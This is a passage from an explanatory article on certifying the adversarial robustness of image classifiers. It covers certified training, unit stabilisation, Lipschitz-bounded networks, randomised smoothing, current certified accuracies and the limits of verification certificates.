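The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The 18 problems for VGG-16, a large ReLU network, include some in which the attacker may alter only one pixel, which leaves most units stable. The transformers are tiny, but their attention layers multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input, so these layers don't split into linear cases. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems also exclude images that a simple method could already verify.

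The traffic-sign result matters most for vehicles, although these networks round their weights or activations to ±1 and don't use ReLU. No program proved robustness in any of the 45 problems, where the limits on the perturbation ranged from 1 to 15 brightness steps.

### Training networks for verification

Ordinary adversarial training doesn't produce networks that a verifier can prove robust. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, ran α,β-CROWN on five adversarially trained networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. It verified none of the first ten images for any network. Ten images are a small sample, since a network with 26% verifiable images would still have none in a sample of ten about 5% of the time. But the networks' robust accuracy under AutoAttack was between 33% and 99%, far above what the verifier could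 prove.

Certified training addresses this by minimising an upper bound on the worst loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss that one attack finds. Wong and Kolter introduced an influential version in 2018. Finding the lowest score under the triangle relaxation is a linear programme, so any feasible solution to its dual problem gives a valid lower bound on that score. They computed a good dual solution in one backward pass, much as the toy calculation reduced the network to a single linear function. The bound depends smoothly on the weights almost everywhere, so gradient descent can raise it. Their MNIST network provably had an error rate below 5.8% at an l-infinity budget of 0.1.

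Gowal and colleagues showed later that year that training on plain interval bounds works better, although these bounds are looser. Training can change the weights until the intervals are accurate. For example, the network max(0, 2·x2) − 0.5 computes the same scores as the toy network around (2, 1), but its interval bounds give the exact minimum of 0.7. Melis and colleagues cite evidence that tighter relaxations make the training loss more discontinuous and harder to optimise.

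The original interval training method raised the perturbation budget from zero over hundreds of passes through the data to keep training stable (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Interval training also greatly reduces clean accuracy, so newer methods add a small share of the interval loss to an adversarial loss. In AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues replace the adversarial loss with one that trains the network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean image.

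### Keeping units stable

Training can also target unstable units directly. In 2018, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues proposed a penalty of −tanh(1 + l·u) for each unit, where l and u are the bounds on its weighted sum. The product l·u is negative only for an unstable unit, so lowering the penalty pushes both bounds to the same side of zero. On their networks, this made exact verification 4 to 13 times faster.

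Relusplitter, a tool that supplied problems for the 2026 competition, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable units, which makes the proof harder. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on how the weights represent the function as well as on how robust the function is.

Singla and Feizi's simplex certificate is the smaller of two l2 distances from the input, one to the decision boundary of the local affine formula and one to the nearest face of the linear region. No attack shorter than both can succeed, because it stays in the region and doesn't reach the boundary there. The certificate can therefore be larger when all the kinks are far away. At (2, 1) it is 0.71, close to the true distance of 0.75. At (1, 1.2) it is only 0.14, because a kink lies that close, although the boundary is 0.95 away.

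*Provable Robustness of ReLU Networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses these distances in a training penalty. The penalty applies when a training image is closer than a chosen threshold to the nearest faces of its region or to the local decision boundary. Training with it enlarges the linear regions around the images, which improves certificates of this kind and leaves fewer cases for an exact verifier to check.

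### Current certified accuracies

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier certifies as robust. The table compares AD-CERT networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same seven-layer convolutional architecture. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and l-infinity budget | Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
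|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | AD-CERT | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

At 8/255, the true robust accuracy of the AD-CERT networks must lie between the proven 35.84% and the 36.69% measured under attack. An attack alone would give only the upper bound. But the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, a vision transformer, has 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Choosing a network with proofs currently means giving up more than half of the robust accuracy measured by attacks, as well as much of the clean accuracy.

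Progress at this budget has been slow. Plain interval training, tuned with current methods, reaches 35.28%, only about half a percentage point less than AD-CERT. Kaulen and colleagues found that earlier papers had often tuned competing methods poorly, and that recent advances are smaller than claimed, especially at large budgets. They recommend comparing methods over their whole range of clean and certified accuracy.

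At smaller perturbation budgets, the verifier's speed now limits certified accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 network with 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy at 2/255, both slightly higher than AD-CERT's. A wider version has only 60.28% certified accuracy, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on another 14.33% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%. In the 2026 competition, 60 problems from such networks were among the hardest, and the winner settled 38 of them.

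### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A small Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without case analysis. If no logit can change by more than the l-infinity size of the perturbation, a perturbation of size at most ε lowers the correct logit by at most ε and raises any other logit by at most ε. If the correct logit leads every other by more than 2ε, no such perturbation can change the prediction, and checking this takes one forward pass.

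*From Approximation to Emergence* notes that such global bounds are often much too loose, and the bound of 790,000 for AlexNet is an example. The method therefore works only for networks whose layers are designed to keep the bound small. For the l2 norm, one can require that no weight matrix stretches any vector, so that the product of the layer bounds is at most 1.

ReLU has a disadvantage in these networks. An inactive unit blocks a signal, and the weights may not grow to make up for the loss. Take the function |x|, which has slope 1 on one side of zero and −1 on the other. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, a kink at zero and weight matrices that stretch nothing can produce at most |x|/2:

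(1/√2)·max(0, x/√2) + (1/√2)·max(0, −x/√2) = |x|/2.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, replaced ReLU with sorting. The simplest version turns a pair of values (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Sorting only rearranges the values, so it doesn't shrink the signal. The pair x/√2 and −x/√2 becomes |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 give exactly |x|. The network is still piecewise linear, but its scores can rise twice as fast with distance from the boundary as with ReLU, so the certified distance, which depends on those scores, can double.

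The advantage appears in experiments at large budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet, a network based on sorting, has 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, both higher than AD-CERT's. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art in this setting. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's, and on TinyImageNet it is ten points below. Sorting is therefore clearly better than ReLU under a strict Lipschitz limit, but at small budgets a ReLU network without that limit does better.

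### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids the structure of the network altogether. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classify each noisy copy and output the most frequent class. If that class has probability p above one half, no change with an l2 norm below

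R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the radius is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst case. Among all classifiers that choose the class with probability p under the noise, the easiest to fool is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. That boundary is exactly σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input.

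The proof uses only the classifier's predictions, so it holds for ReLU, GELU or any other activation function. It also works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correct within an l2 radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification. Neither interval training nor exact verification comes close to these results on full-size photographs.

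However, the guarantee is only probabilistic. Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates a lower limit from samples, typically with a 0.1% risk of error for each image. On average, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could therefore be wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the estimate supports a radius of only 3.8σ.

Smoothing with Gaussian noise suits the l2 norm much better than l-infinity. Covering every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value in a CIFAR-10 picture requires an l2 radius of 1.74. The noise must then have a standard deviation σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the brightness range, and few classifiers can recognise much in such noisy pictures.

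### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the kind and size of change it is defined for. An l-infinity certificate for 8/255 doesn't cover stickers on road signs, and it covers l2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget.

Researchers can define other sets of changes, but the sets they can verify are still small. One competition test set covers camera movements in an indoor scene, with networks of up to 7.4 million parameters. The winner settled 99 of the 100 problems, but the movements were about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera.

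A certificate applies to only one image. Certified accuracy summarises results on the test set, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next picture a car's camera takes. Running the verifier on each new picture is quick for a Lipschitz-bounded network but may take many minutes with branch and bound. Without the correct label, though, the proof shows only that the prediction stays the same under small perturbations, even if the network has mistaken a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

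A proof is also only as reliable as the software that produces it. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. Another program, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the winner settled 123. The test set excludes images with known counterexamples, so testing on it can hardly show whether ACT's claims are false.

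Many verifiers also treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, so a score very close to zero can change sign when the network runs. PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies the same problem for Lipschitz certificates, using image classifiers with 8 to 12 hidden layers. According to Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal for the competition is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.
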